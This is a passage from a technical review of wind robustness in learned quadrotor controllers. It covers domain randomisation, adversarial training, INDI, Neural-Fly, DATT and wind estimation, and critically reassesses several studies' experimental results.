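4. Repeat with new winds.

For flights at a fixed height, Al Tasim and Sun randomly draw a mean wind of 3 to 12 metres per second and a turbulence intensity of 5% to 25%. For climbs to 600 metres, they also draw a shear exponent of 0.08 to 0.15. At 0.15, the wind at the top is 1.85 times as fast as at 10 metres, so they avoid combining the strongest winds with the strongest shear. Habel and colleagues place a fan randomly near the gate and switch it on in only some episodes, so their policy also practises in calm air.

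The aim of the loop is to find the policy $\pi$ with the best average result over all the winds it might meet:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\big[R(\pi,w)\big]$$

Here $R(\pi,w)$ is the policy's expected total reward in wind $w$, and $p$ is the distribution the simulator draws from. A batch of flights in many different winds gives an estimate of this average, so PPO works unchanged. The designer's choice of $p$ matters a great deal, because a wind that occurs in 1% of training flights has only 1% of the weight in the average, even if the drone crashes in it every time.

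### Training for the worst wind

Adversarial training replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{w\in W}\; R(\pi,w)$$

$W$ is the set of permitted disturbances. Typically a second learner, the adversary, chooses the disturbance and earns reward when the policy does badly, and the two take turns improving.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control* (2021) takes the worst-case approach. It argues that domain randomisation requires knowing the distribution in advance and produces policies that only work within it. However, adversarial training also requires advance knowledge to set limits on the adversary, which could otherwise choose a wind that no drone could survive.

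The earlier example of a drone flying past the edge of a wall shows how the two objectives differ. The drone loses one point for each metre of margin, because of the extra time, and ten points for a collision. Suppose the standard deviation of its position is 1 centimetre in calm air and 10 centimetres in gusts. The best margins are then as follows.

| Training | Margin in calm air | Margin in gusts | Collisions in gusts |
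|---|---|---|---|
| Policy can observe how gusty it is | 0.035 m | 0.27 m | 0.3% |
| Average over flights, half of them gusty | 0.245 m | 0.245 m | 0.7% |
| Average over flights, 1% of them gusty | 0.036 m | 0.036 m | 36% |
| Worst case | 0.27 m | 0.27 m | 0.3% |

If gusts are rare in training, the policy that performs best on average almost ignores them, and the drone then hits the wall in more than a third of its gusty flights. The worst-case policy is safe in gusts however rare they are, but it keeps the wide margin even when there are no gusts. It also depends heavily on the limits given to the adversary. If the adversary could make the drone's position vary by half a metre, the margin would grow to about a metre in all weather.

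In practice, it is not settled whether to draw disturbances at random or let an adversary choose them. The adversarial algorithms that Glossop and colleagues tested on a simulated cart and pole did no better overall than ordinary ones. Marquis and Farhood had let an adversary choose the errors in their aircraft's aerodynamic model in earlier work, but in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) they drew those errors at random within the same limits.

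### The price of not knowing the wind

The second row of the table shows the conservatism cost, the loss of performance in easy conditions that domain randomisation usually causes. In calm air, the policy in that row keeps seven times the margin it needs because it can't detect that the air is calm. A policy without memory always responds to the same observation in the same way, or with the same probabilities, so its response has to be safe in every wind that could have produced that observation.

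The performance loss grows with the range of conditions used in training. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) varied the mass, motors and other vehicle parameters by different amounts in training. The drone held its height less accurately with too little variation, and its performance fell significantly with too much. The paper recommends varying these parameters by 10% to 20%. That work didn't involve wind. It also used the same rewards for every amount of variation, so better-tuned rewards might have reduced the loss.

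A policy without memory can still infer something about the wind from its current observation. For example, a hovering drone's tilt roughly indicates the direction and strength of a steady wind. Tilt is a less reliable guide during manoeuvres, when the drone also tilts to accelerate.

### Wind training in AirSim

Andres, Martinez and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback in *Evaluating reinforcement learning-based neural controllers for quadcopter navigation in windy conditions*, using AirSim, an open-source drone simulator. Their PPO policies chose a velocity ten times a second, and a conventional flight controller carried it out. The drone flew four routes, both in calm air and in a 10 m/s wind from random directions. A flight was successful if the drone passed within 0.5 metres of every waypoint.

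The table shows the average success rate and number of steps, including failed flights. In the rows with training wind, the wind changed every 1.5 seconds.

| Training | Success, calm | Steps, calm | Success, wind | Steps, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 100% | 66 | 82% | 131 |
| 5 m/s | 100% | 69 | 89% | 108 |
| 10 m/s | 96% | 93 | 97% | 85 |
| 0–10 m/s | 96% | 81 | 78% | 123 |
| 10 m/s, wind observed | 100% | 81 | 98% | 98 |
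| 0–10 m/s, wind observed | 100% | 70 | 98% | 92 |
| No wind, 0.1 m waypoint tolerance | 100% | 58 | 100% | 84 |

Training in a 10 m/s wind raised the success rate in wind from 82% to 97%, but the drone needed about 40% more steps in calm air. Andres and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and efficiency. Some of the loss probably occurred simply because the policy never trained in calm air, as the wind speed was always 10 m/s. The drone was slower in calm air than in wind.

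The policies trained in winds of 0 to 10 m/s provide a cleaner test, since their training included light winds. When they had no information about the wind, they did slightly worse in the windy test than the policies trained in calm air. When Andres and colleagues added the wind vector to the observations, the success rate in wind rose from 78% to 98%, and the number of steps in calm air fell from 81 to 70. The training winds were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that not knowing the wind was the main problem. But the simulator gave the policy the exact wind, while a real drone would have to measure or estimate it.

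The team also calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributes to a network's output. Policies trained in wind without observing it relied more on roll, pitch and rotation rates than policies that did observe it. They may have been using the drone's tilt as an indirect measurement of the wind.

The policies that did best in the windy test apparently trained without any wind. In training, they had to come within 0.1 metres of each waypoint instead of 0.5. They completed every windy test flight and were also the fastest in calm air. They probably coped with the wind because they aimed closer to the centre of each waypoint, so the wind could push them further off course before they missed it.

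The differences between similar rows are not reliable. Each training method had only three seeds, and small changes had large effects. Changing the 10 m/s training wind every 3 seconds instead of every 1.5 reduced success in wind from 97% to 84%. Andres and colleagues also tested each policy about 20 times during training and reported the best result for calm air and the best for wind, so the two halves of a row may come from different stages of training. Choosing the best result also makes every number somewhat too good.

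The comparison with classical control is weaker still. The classical controllers were two path-following functions supplied with AirSim, one of which completed at most 20% of its flights in wind. By default, both functions aim for an accuracy of 0.5 metres and can settle just outside it, so they were poorly suited to a test with the same tolerance.

### When training in gusts gained nothing

Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, found that training in gusts peaking at up to 10 m/s made their best network perform slightly worse. The network controlled how fast a simulated Crazyflie rotated, and the target rotation rates changed up to several times a second.

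The best network trained in calm air performed almost as well in gusts as in calm air. In gusts, it came within 5% of the new target inside half a second 98.5% of the time, and it kept its overshoot within the permitted 10% of the change equally often. For the best network trained in gusts with the same algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), these figures were 97.7% and 93.0%. The gust-trained network also had a larger average lasting error, at 1.5% of the change compared with 0.4%.

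The comparison isn't entirely fair to gust training because the networks had different inputs. The best calm-trained networks needed only the three errors in rotation rate. For gust training, the team added seven inputs, four for the size and direction of the gust and three for the drone's velocity. They had found in calm air that networks with more inputs could do worse because training had to cover more combinations. Selection may also have affected the result, as only 9 of about 5,000 controllers met all the team's requirements.

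The gusts were also not much of a challenge, because gusts push a small quadrotor sideways much more than they rotate it, and this task measured only rotation. The better of the two PID controllers reached its targets about 70% of the time with or without gusts. Bernini and colleagues think their networks trained in calm air were robust because training started from a very wide range of states, which would fit the results for simulated walking robots described earlier.

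Fixed-wing aircraft are a harder test. *Model-Free versus Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Fixed-Wing UAV Attitude Control* (Olivares, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of learned controller, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, at holding the roll and pitch of a simulated flying wing. TD-MPC learns a model of the aircraft and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. The researchers trained and tested all three in turbulence and, separately, in gusts. The steady wind in training reached 23 m/s, faster than the aircraft's airspeed of 17 m/s.

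In calm air, the learned controllers did clearly better than a PID controller at steep attitudes, with TD-MPC's error less than half the PID controller's. The wind tests used only moderate attitudes, and in them the learned controllers had no advantage. In turbulence, PPO and TD-MPC about matched the PID controller. In gusts, PPO matched it and TD-MPC was slightly worse. SAC was clearly worse in both. The PID controller did this well even though its gains were tuned in calm air and the learned controllers had trained in the same kinds of wind as the test.

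Olivares and colleagues suggest that hidden wind disrupts training because the same action, taken after the same observation, can lead to different outcomes depending on whether a gust hits. The algorithm then receives conflicting feedback about that action. They think PPO coped better than SAC because PPO limits the size of each update. They did not test either explanation separately. The wind was also only partly hidden, since the controllers observed their airspeed and the angles at which the air met the aircraft. These measurements show a gust once it has arrived but not when the next one will come.

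Marquis and Farhood describe another difficulty, which can arise even if the policy knows the conditions. If different conditions need very different behaviour, their training updates push the same network weights in opposite directions. The result may be an overly cautious compromise, or a policy that works well only in the most common conditions.

Their remedy is a hypernetwork, a second network that adjusts the weights of the first to suit the conditions. The team trained policies for a small aeroplane in random steady wind of 3 to 5 m/s with Dryden gusts, sensor noise and jammed control surfaces. Every policy received data on which surfaces had jammed and at what angle. Those that received it through a hypernetwork performed better than those that received it as ordinary inputs, especially when the failures changed during the flight. The hypernetwork adjusted the weights in response to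 the failures, not the wind, so it is unclear whether it would help as much with gusts.

Training in wind can also require a different reward. In a crosswind, an aeroplane has to point partly into the wind to stay on its path. Marquis and Farhood therefore rewarded the policy for moving in the right direction, whichever way the nose pointed.

### Random pushes instead of wind

Many teams apply random forces to the drone instead of simulating wind. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses forces of up to a tenth of the drone's weight, along with small random torques and noisy sensor readings, partly to stop the policy from memorising a fixed sequence of commands. For Al Tasim and Sun's 2.59-kilogram quadrotor, a tenth of the weight would equal the drag in a wind of about 10 m/s.

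*Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) trains a drone to fly through narrow gaps while random pushes disturb it. Each push lasts a third of a second and accelerates the drone by up to 2 m/s² along one axis and 1 m/s² along the other two. The largest push along the first axis changes the drone's speed by 0.67 m/s and moves it about 11 centimetres before it ends. At each step without a push, a new one has a 10% chance of starting, so the drone is pushed about two thirds of the time when conditions allow.

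No push starts when the drone is within 1.5 metres of the gap or rotating quickly. This keeps the task feasible but gives the policy little practice with gusts at the most dangerous moment. The published description also gives only positive values for the pushes, so they would always act in the same direction along each axis, whereas real wind can come from any side. If the code does the same, the average push along the first axis is about 0.7 m/s², and a policy could partly cancel it with a constant tilt of 4 degrees.

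Like the wind in LunarLander, these pushes don't weaken when the drone drifts with them. They are also too short to simulate a sustained wind. Experiments can test whether these simplifications matter.

### Huang's comparison of five training winds

Huang tested directly whether a more realistic training wind produces a more robust policy. There were five training conditions:

- no wind
- 1-cosine gusts
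- von Kármán turbulence
- turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts
- wind from a large-eddy simulation

Huang trained five PPO policies in each condition, each with a different seed. The policies had to hover the 0.83-kilogram racing quadrotor at a height of 1 metre by commanding its four motors directly. Training lasted a million steps. The simulator drew a new wind for each episode, except in the windless condition.

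Every policy then flew in all five kinds of wind at various speeds. A flight counted as a crash if the drone hit the ground, tilted by more than 60 degrees or left the permitted space. Huang also tested a PID controller and a geometric controller, for a total of 7,290 flights.

The table gives the tracking RMSE (the root-mean-square distance from the target) in metres, with the crash rate in brackets. The nominal wind speed was 8 m/s in the four windy columns.

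| Controller | Calm | Gusts | Turbulence | Vortices and fronts | Large-eddy wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained without wind | 0.31 (6%) | 0.31 (6%) | 0.31 (8%) | 0.31 (6%) | 0.31 (10%) |
| PPO, trained in gusts | 0.29 (0%) | 0.29 (2%) | 0.29 (2%) | 0.29 (2%) | 0.30 (2%) |
| PPO, trained in turbulence | 0.31 (8%) | 0.31 (6%) | 0.32 (8%) | 0.32 (8%) | 0.33 (14%) |
| PPO, trained in vortices and fronts | 0.30 (2%) | 0.30 (2%) | 0.29 (0%) | 0.29 (0%) | 0.29 (0%) |
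| PPO, trained in large-eddy wind | 0.30 (4%) | 0.29 (4%) | 0.29 (2%) | 0.29 (0%) | 0.29 (0%) |
| PID | 0.31 (0%) | 0.87 (100%) | 0.87 (100%) | 0.87 (100%) | 0.87 (100%) |
| Geometric | 0.29 (0%) | 0.16 (0%) | 0.14 (0%) | 0.14 (0%) | 0.14 (0%) |

Huang concludes that the choice of training wind makes little difference. Policies did not do noticeably better in the kind of wind they had trained in, and even those trained without wind crashed in only 10% of their flights in the large-eddy wind. Huang therefore recommends training in simple gusts, which take far less computation to simulate.

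### The classical baselines

The PID controller's 100% crash rate is very weak evidence about PID control, because its gains came from a 27-gram Crazyflie and Huang didn't retune them for a racer thirty times as heavy. Huang describes the gains earlier in the paper as tuned for calm hovering, but makes clear when discussing the failure that they were the Crazyflie's. In one wind comparison, every PID flight ended about 0.2 seconds after the start, while the drone was still climbing, so the error of 0.87 metres is mostly the distance between the starting point and the target.

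The geometric controller is a much better baseline because Huang tuned its gains on the racer in calm air. It never crashed at any wind speed, and its error in wind was about half that of the learned policies. After reaching the target, it stayed within centimetres, while the learned policies typically strayed by about 10 centimetres. Its commands were also smoother, and its thrust variations at 10 Hz had about a tenth as much power as theirs.

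The geometric controller's error appears larger in calm air than in wind because of how Huang measured it. In calm air, the flight stopped once the drone was within a tenth of a millimetre of its target, so the initial climb made up most of the record. In wind, the flight continued, and the long hover lowered the average error.

The classical controllers also flew fewer times than the 50 flights per cell given in the table's caption. The 25 learned policies account for 6,750 flights, at ten per policy in each of 27 conditions. The remaining 540 flights work out to ten per condition for each of the two classical controllers. The geometric controller's record is still impressive over the whole campaign, but each 0% in its row is based on only ten flights.

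### Which training wind was best?

Huang writes that the gust-trained policies had the lowest crash rate in every test wind, but the table contradicts this. The gust-trained policies crashed in 2% of flights in turbulence, vortices and the large-eddy wind, whereas the vortex-trained policies never crashed in those winds. Each cell of the table covers 50 flights, so 2% is a single crash, and neither group is clearly better.

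Adding up the five test winds gives a better picture, with 250 flights per group:

| Training wind | Crashes in 250 flights |
|---|---|
| Vortices and fronts | 2 |
| Gusts | 4 |
| Large-eddy wind | 5 |
| None | 18 |
| Turbulence | 22 |

These totals seem to differ between the training groups. The turbulence-trained group crashed eleven times as often as the vortex-trained group overall, and in the large-eddy wind it crashed seven times while the vortex-trained group never crashed. If all the flights were independent, a difference of seven to none in 50 flights each would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

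But the flights were not independent, because each group's flights came from only five policies. One policy that crashed in seven of its ten flights would explain the 14%. The comparison would then be one failed training run in five against none in five, which could easily be luck. The table doesn't show how the crashes were distributed among the policies.

A few bad policies may have been responsible. The groups that crashed most in wind also crashed in calm air, where the turbulence-trained policies failed in 8% of their flights. It is also hard to see why training in turbulence alone would be worse than training without wind, when training in turbulence with vortices gave the best result. The crash rates may mostly reflect how reliably PPO learned to hover in each set of five runs.

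So the data don't settle whether the training wind matters. With five policies per group, the experiment could easily miss a real difference of several percentage points.

### How hard was the test?

The racer has enough control authority to handle an 8 m/s wind easily, and the large-eddy wind was slower than that at the height where the drones hovered. None of the learned policies reached full thrust in any of their 6,750 flights, even at 12 m/s. In a test this easy, policies with very different abilities could get nearly the same score.

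The drag may also have been too low, because Huang gave the much larger racer the same drag coefficient as the 27-gram Crazyflie. A higher coefficient could make the test considerably harder.

The error measurements don't distinguish the policies much either. Each flight began with a climb of almost a metre, so the learned policies had an RMSE of about 0.3 metres even in calm air, and wind added little to that.

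The paper also gives two different ranges for the training winds, 0 to 8 m/s in one passage and 0 to 12 m/s in another. The difference affects how to interpret the tests at 12 m/s, where no group of learned policies crashed in more than 12% of its flights. If training stopped at 8 m/s, these tests were out of distribution and the result is more impressive. Huang attributes the flat results partly to the full coverage of the training winds, but that can't explain why policies trained without wind also did fairly well.

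### The 27-gram drone

Huang repeated the experiment on the Crazyflie, with 5,040 flights and three times as much training per policy. This test was much harder, and the learned policies crashed in between 36% and 58% of their flights in 8 m/s turbulence.

In 8 m/s turbulence, the policies trained without wind had the lowest crash rate on this drone, and the vortex-trained policies, which did best on the racer, had the highest. Huang writes that gust training ranked first on this drone too, but that can't be true in this turbulence. The training winds did not rank consistently across the two drones, and more realistic wind had no visible benefit on either.

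Huang concludes that control authority limits robustness on small drones, so designers should fit stronger motors before they work on making the training wind realistic. This may be right at 12 m/s, where every controller failed. But in 8 m/s turbulence, the geometric controller crashed in only 0% to 10% of its flights with the same drone and motors. The drone therefore had enough authority to survive most of those flights, and the learned policies were limited at that speed by how they used it.

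Huang's estimate that an 8 m/s wind pushes with 40% of the Crazyflie's authority is also uncertain. Bernini and colleagues used the same kind of drag law for the same type of drone, and their drag coefficients give only about 12%. If the smaller figure applies to Huang's simulator, a lack of thrust is an even less likely explanation.

The PID controller, this time with gains meant for the Crazyflie, crashed in 60% to 90% of its flights at the same wind speed. In calm air and light wind, it beat the geometric controller, which had no integral term. So a classical controller is not automatically a strong baseline, even on the drone it was designed for.

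All of these results come from simulated hovering. Huang didn't test sharp turns or flight close to obstacles, where the timing and shape of gusts might matter more because a brief gust at the wrong moment can cause a collision. For a first real flight of the racer, Huang recommends modelling the motors and sensors accurately before making the turbulence more realistic. For small drones, Huang recommends a geometric controller with an onboard estimate of the wind, and a learned policy that only guides the controller.

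## Estimating and cancelling wind during flight

A policy trained in random winds must still respond the same way to winds it can't tell apart, and fixed feedback has a similar limit. With the feedback controller from the earlier sections, Al Tasim and Sun's 2.59-kilogram quadrotor would settle 33 centimetres downwind of its target in a 12 m/s wind. A higher gain would reduce this offset but make the drone more sensitive to noise and delay, and an accumulated-sum term would remove the offset only slowly. Given the force on the drone, a controller could cancel it before the drone drifted far.

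### How motion reveals wind

Small drones rarely carry wind sensors. Smeur, de Croon and Chu (2017), in *Cascaded Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Control for MAV Disturbance Rejection*, point out that measuring wind from every direction would take at least six airspeed probes, which are unreliable at low speed. But the drone's own motion also contains the information. By Newton's second law, the force that thrust and gravity don't explain is

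$$\mathbf{F} = m(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{g}) - \mathbf{T}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the drone's acceleration, $\mathbf{g}$ is gravity and $\mathbf{T}$ is the thrust. An accelerometer measures $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{g}$ directly. The attitude gives the direction of the thrust, and the motor speeds or commands give its size.

When the drone above hovers in the 12 m/s wind, its acceleration is zero, but it tilts by 7.5 degrees and its thrust pulls it upwind with a force of 3.4 newtons. The unexplained force is therefore 3.4 newtons downwind, and solving the drag formula for wind speed recovers the 12 m/s.

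This estimate is more accurate in strong wind than in light wind. A tilt error of 0.6° changes the calculated force by 0.27 newtons. At 12 m/s, that shifts the estimated wind speed by about 0.5 m/s, but at 3 m/s the force error is larger than the drag.

The unexplained force also includes the effects of a heavier battery, a weak motor or a poor drag model. A controller can cancel the force without identifying its cause.

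### Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion

Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) cancels the force without modelling wind or drag. Suppose the drone had thrust $\mathbf{T}_0$ and acceleration $\mathbf{a}_0$ a moment ago. If the wind force has hardly changed since then, subtracting Newton's law at the two moments removes both gravity and wind:

$$\mathbf{T} = \mathbf{T}_0 + m\,(\mathbf{a}_{des} - \mathbf{a}_0)$$

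The controller takes the thrust it was already producing and adds whatever is needed to get from the measured acceleration to the desired one, $\mathbf{a}_{des}$. On the small quadrotor that Smeur and colleagues flew, each cycle has four steps:

1. A position controller calculates the desired acceleration from the position and velocity errors.
2. A filter removes vibration from the accelerometer signal. The same filter delays the thrust estimate, so that $\mathbf{T}_0$ and $\mathbf{a}_0$ describe the same moment.
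3. The law above gives the new thrust vector.
4. An inner controller, also using INDI, turns the drone to point its thrust that way and adjusts the motors.

The cycle repeats 512 times a second. If one correction is too small because the thrust model is slightly wrong, the accelerometer measures the remaining error and the next cycle corrects it. *Accurate Tracking of Aggressive Quadrotor Trajectories using Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion* (2018) found in simulation that an incremental controller eliminated the steady error caused by a constant force, while a non-incremental version did not.

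INDI can't cancel a change in the wind that happens between the measurement and the response. For a push that rises and falls at frequency $f$, the share that remains is

$$\left|1 - H(f)\,M(f)\right|$$

where $H$ is the response of the filter and $M$ is the response of the drone's tilt to a command. Both are close to 1 for slow changes and lag behind fast ones. With the filter and gains that Smeur and colleagues published, the formula gives these values, before the position controller adds its own correction:

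| Frequency of the push | Length of the gust pattern in an 8 m/s wind | Share of the push that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 Hz | 80 m | 7% |
| 0.5 Hz | 16 m | 36% |
| 1 Hz | 8 m | 70% |
| 1.5 Hz | 5.3 m | 99% |
| 3 Hz | 2.7 m | 157% |

Above about 1.5 Hz, the correction arrives so late that it adds to the push. This barely affects the drone's position, because a push of 1 m/s² at 3 Hz moves it by only a few millimetres. Position control is worst at around 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, where gusts are slow enough to move the drone but too fast for INDI to remove most of the push.

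For slow changes, the total delay is about 115 milliseconds, of which the filter causes 22 and tilting the drone causes 93. A lighter filter would therefore help only a little with sideways gusts, and it would pass more noise to the motors. Vertical gusts are easier to cancel because the propellers only have to change speed. By the same calculation, the limit for vertical gusts is about 4 Hz.

Smeur and colleagues tested the INDI controller by flying a drone in and out of a 10 m/s wind-tunnel stream. The drone's largest position error averaged about 0.2 metres with INDI, compared with 1.5 metres with a PID controller. About half a second after the drone entered the stream, INDI had brought its acceleration back to the desired value.

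The PID controller was a reasonable baseline. The team tuned it by hand for the fastest response without oscillation, and both versions used INDI for attitude, so only the position control differed. But the drone received its position only four times a second, to imitate GPS, which limits PID more than INDI because INDI also uses the accelerometer. The test therefore shows the value of measuring acceleration when position updates are slow, and the gap between the two might be smaller with faster updates.

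In outdoor take-offs on a day with an average wind of 5.1 m/s, the largest error averaged 0.24 metres with INDI and 0.85 metres with PID. The team flew all the PID flights first, so a change in the wind could have affected the comparison. INDI is also vulnerable to accelerometer bias, because a constant error in measured acceleration pushes the drone off target. Smeur and colleagues estimated the bias by comparing the accelerometer with slow changes in the measured velocity.

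### INDI underneath a learned policy

Habel and colleagues used INDI as the lower layer of GustPilot. A PPO policy chooses a velocity to take the drone through the next gate, and INDI carries it out. They compared this with the same arrangement using the Crazyflie's default PID controller in place of INDI, flying each controller ten times in each of four scenarios. The table gives the number of completed flights and the team's overall score.

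| Scenario | Completed, INDI | Completed, PID | Score, INDI | Score, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 10 | 9 | 98.8% | 88.9% |
| Four fixed fans | 10 | 0 | 97.2% | 0% |
| One fan following the drone | 10 | 6 | 92.5% | 58.3% |
| Moving fan and moving gate | 9 | 0 | 90.0% | 0% |

Habel and colleagues report average success rates of 94.6% for INDI and 36.0% for PID, although the PID scores in their table average 36.8%. Each score averages the shares of flights completed, gates passed, and gates passed without a hit, and is zero if no flight finished. INDI completed 39 of 40 flights and PID completed 15.

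INDI's tracking error was between 0.11 and 0.13 metres in all four scenarios, so the fans barely affected it. This is strong evidence for INDI on a 50-gram drone in this kind of wind. The evidence against PID, the default controller, is weaker because the paper doesn't describe tuning it for this drone. The wind also differed between flights, because a person moved the fan by hand in two scenarios. When the fan followed the drone, the measured airspeed was 3.5 m/s for INDI and 1.67 m/s for PID, so PID failed more often in apparently weaker wind.

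The experiment compares inner loops and doesn't isolate what the learned policy contributes. The policy has no wind measurement and no memory, so it can detect a gust only through the aircraft's current motion. Testing whether the policy helps would have required flying INDI with a conventional path planner, or with a policy trained without fans.

GustPilot also departs from the rule that thrust and acceleration should have the same delay. It filters acceleration at 6 Hz and thrust at 10 Hz, so the thrust signal is delayed about 15 milliseconds less. The results suggest the mismatch did little harm at speeds up to 1.35 m/s.

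### Neural-Fly: a learned model of the force

INDI has to keep remeasuring the unexplained force, which can change quickly even in a constant wind. If a drone flies back and forth at up to 1.25 m/s along an 8.5 m/s wind, its airspeed varies between 7.25 and 9.75 m/s. Drag is about 80% higher at the top of that range than at the bottom, so a lagging estimate is wrong for most of each lap.

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, reduced this lag by learning how the force depends on the drone's own motion. They split the force into two parts:

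$$\mathbf{F} \approx \phi(x)\,a$$

The neural network $\phi$ takes the drone's motion, attitude and motor commands ($x$) as input and captures the patterns common to all winds. The coefficients $a$ describe the current wind. When the drone turns, the output of $\phi$ changes at once, so the controller doesn't have to wait for a new force measurement.

To train the network, the team flew a 2.6-kilogram quadrotor along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 m/s. They calculated the unexplained force and trained $\phi$ so that a suitable set of coefficients could reproduce that force in each wind. Meanwhile, a second network learned to identify the wind from the output of $\phi$, and the training penalized $\phi$ when the wind was easy to identify. This moved the information about the wind into the coefficients.

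In flight, $\phi$ stays fixed and only the coefficients change:

$$\dot{\hat a} = -\lambda \hat a - P\phi^{\top}R^{-1}(\phi\hat a - y) + P\phi^{\top}s$$

The first term gradually reduces the influence of old wind. The second corrects for the difference between the predicted force $\phi\hat a$ and the measured force $y$, and the third responds to the tracking error $s$. As in a Kalman filter, $P$ makes the correction larger for coefficients that are still uncertain, and $R$ makes it smaller when the measurements are noisy. A classical controller then subtracts the predicted force. The network never outputs a command, so Neural-Fly is not a learned flight controller in the sense used here.

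O'Connell and colleagues proved that the tracking error shrinks to within a bound. The bound grows with the learned model's error, the measurement noise and how fast the coefficients change, so the guarantee is weaker in gusty wind.

They tested the method on a figure-eight in a wind tunnel. L1 adaptive control, one of the baselines, estimates the force by comparing the drone's predicted and measured velocities. The table gives tracking RMSE in centimetres. In the last column, the wind varied by 2.4 m/s around 8.5 m/s.

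| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear controller with accumulated sum | 11.9 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 23.9 | 31.2 |
| INDI | 7.3 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 13.0 |
| Neural-Fly without the learned model | 5.4 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Neural-Fly, model from another drone | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
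| Neural-Fly | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 7.6 |

The fourth row is a good control because it uses the same adaptation law without the network. The learned model cut the error by 23% to 41%, and a model learned on a different drone worked nearly as well.

The advantage over INDI was largest in still air, at 56%, and smallest in the strongest wind, at 12%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from modelling the drone's own aerodynamics. The 12.1 m/s test wind was also about twice as fast as the strongest wind in training.

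INDI was also at a disadvantage because all the controllers ran at 50 Hz, with 15 to 30 milliseconds of computing and communication delay, whereas Smeur and colleagues had run INDI at 512 Hz. O'Connell and colleagues acknowledge that the best earlier INDI results relied on fast updates and direct measurements of motor speed. Their comparison is fair for an ordinary autopilot with a small onboard computer, but it doesn't show how well INDI would perform on faster hardware.

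The varying wind changed slowly, with a period of 6.28 seconds. Each lap took the same time, so the drone met nearly the same wind at the same point on every lap. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the controller handles sudden gusts. Outdoors, Neural-Fly had a mean error of 7.5 centimetres in wind of up to 4.9 m/s, but the team reports no outdoor results for other controllers.

### DATT: a policy that receives the estimated force

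Huang, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *DATT*, gave a force estimate to a reinforcement-learning policy. The policy receives the drone's state, the next 0.6 seconds of the desired path and the disturbance force. It outputs total thrust and rotation rates. The simulator supplies the true force during training, and L1 adaptive control estimates it on the real drone. (One passage of the paper says instead that the estimator also runs during training.)

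This arrangement gives the policy an easier task than recognising wind from its motion. A separate algorithm estimates the force, and the policy learns how to fly with a given force. In training, the force started at a random value of up to 3.5 m/s² and then changed by a random walk. By the paper's figures, it typically drifted by only 0.3 m/s² along each axis in a ten-second episode. The policy therefore practised with nearly constant forces, and coping with faster changes depended on the L1 estimator.

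The team flew a 40-gram Crazyflie in unsteady fan wind with a cardboard plate hanging from it to increase the drag. On smooth paths, DATT's error was up to 48% smaller than that of a classical controller with the same L1 estimate. On zigzag paths, which no drone can follow exactly, its error was 34% smaller than that of an adaptive model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. Without the L1 estimate, the drone crashed when flying DATT in this wind.

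These comparisons are more informative about the policy than a test against plain PID would be, because the baselines also adapted to the wind. The policy's advantage isn't specific to wind, though. DATT's errors were already 34% to 36% smaller than the adaptive baselines' on smooth paths in the main tracking tests, before the team added the fans and the plate. The crash shows that this policy needs its force input, but a policy trained without that input might have learned to cope without it.

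### An explicit wind estimate

Al Tasim and Sun estimate the wind's velocity instead of its force. Their estimator is a recurrent network, which reads measurements in order and retains information from earlier ones. It takes six seconds of data, including the drone's motion, its commands and the difference between commanded and measured force. It also takes averages over the previous 10 and 30 seconds, which proved decisive because they smooth out gusts and leave the steady drag.

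The network learned from simulated flights in 1,000 wind cases. In new winds, its estimate had an error of 1.05 m/s over individual six-second windows and 0.40 m/s when averaged over a whole flight. The policy uses the estimate as it arrives, after a three-second smoothing filter, so the error during flight is probably closer to 1 m/s, although the paper describes the 0.40 figure as the one relevant to the controller. The estimated direction was more accurate in strong wind, as the force calculation above suggests, with an error of 2.1° above 16 m/s compared with 5.3° below 4 m/s.

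A PPO policy receives the estimate and adds corrections to a classical controller's thrust and torques. Across 225 simulated flights in winds of 4 to 12 m/s, it reduced the average horizontal tracking error by 48%, from 1.32 to 0.68 metres. It did better than the classical controller in every pair of flights with the same wind and sensor noise.

Al Tasim and Sun also flew the trained policy with its two wind inputs set to zero, to separate the benefit of the wind estimate from general flying skill. The table gives average errors in metres, and its last column shows how much of the improvement disappeared without the estimate.

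| Mean wind | Classical controller | Policy, wind inputs zero | Policy with wind estimate | Share due to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 38% |
| 8 m/s | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 66% |
| 12 m/s | 2.74 | 1.68 | 1.03 | 38% |
| All speeds | 1.32 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 48% |

By this measure, the wind estimate accounted for slightly less than half the improvement. Its share was smaller at 12 m/s, but its benefit in metres was greatest at that speed.

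Al Tasim and Sun call this a conservative measure, but it could exaggerate the value of the estimate. A wind input of zero falsely indicates calm air, rather than unknown wind, and could make the policy choose the wrong correction. A policy trained without wind inputs might learn to use its tilt and tracking error instead, as some of the policies in the AirSim experiment appeared to do. Measuring that difference would require separate training runs.

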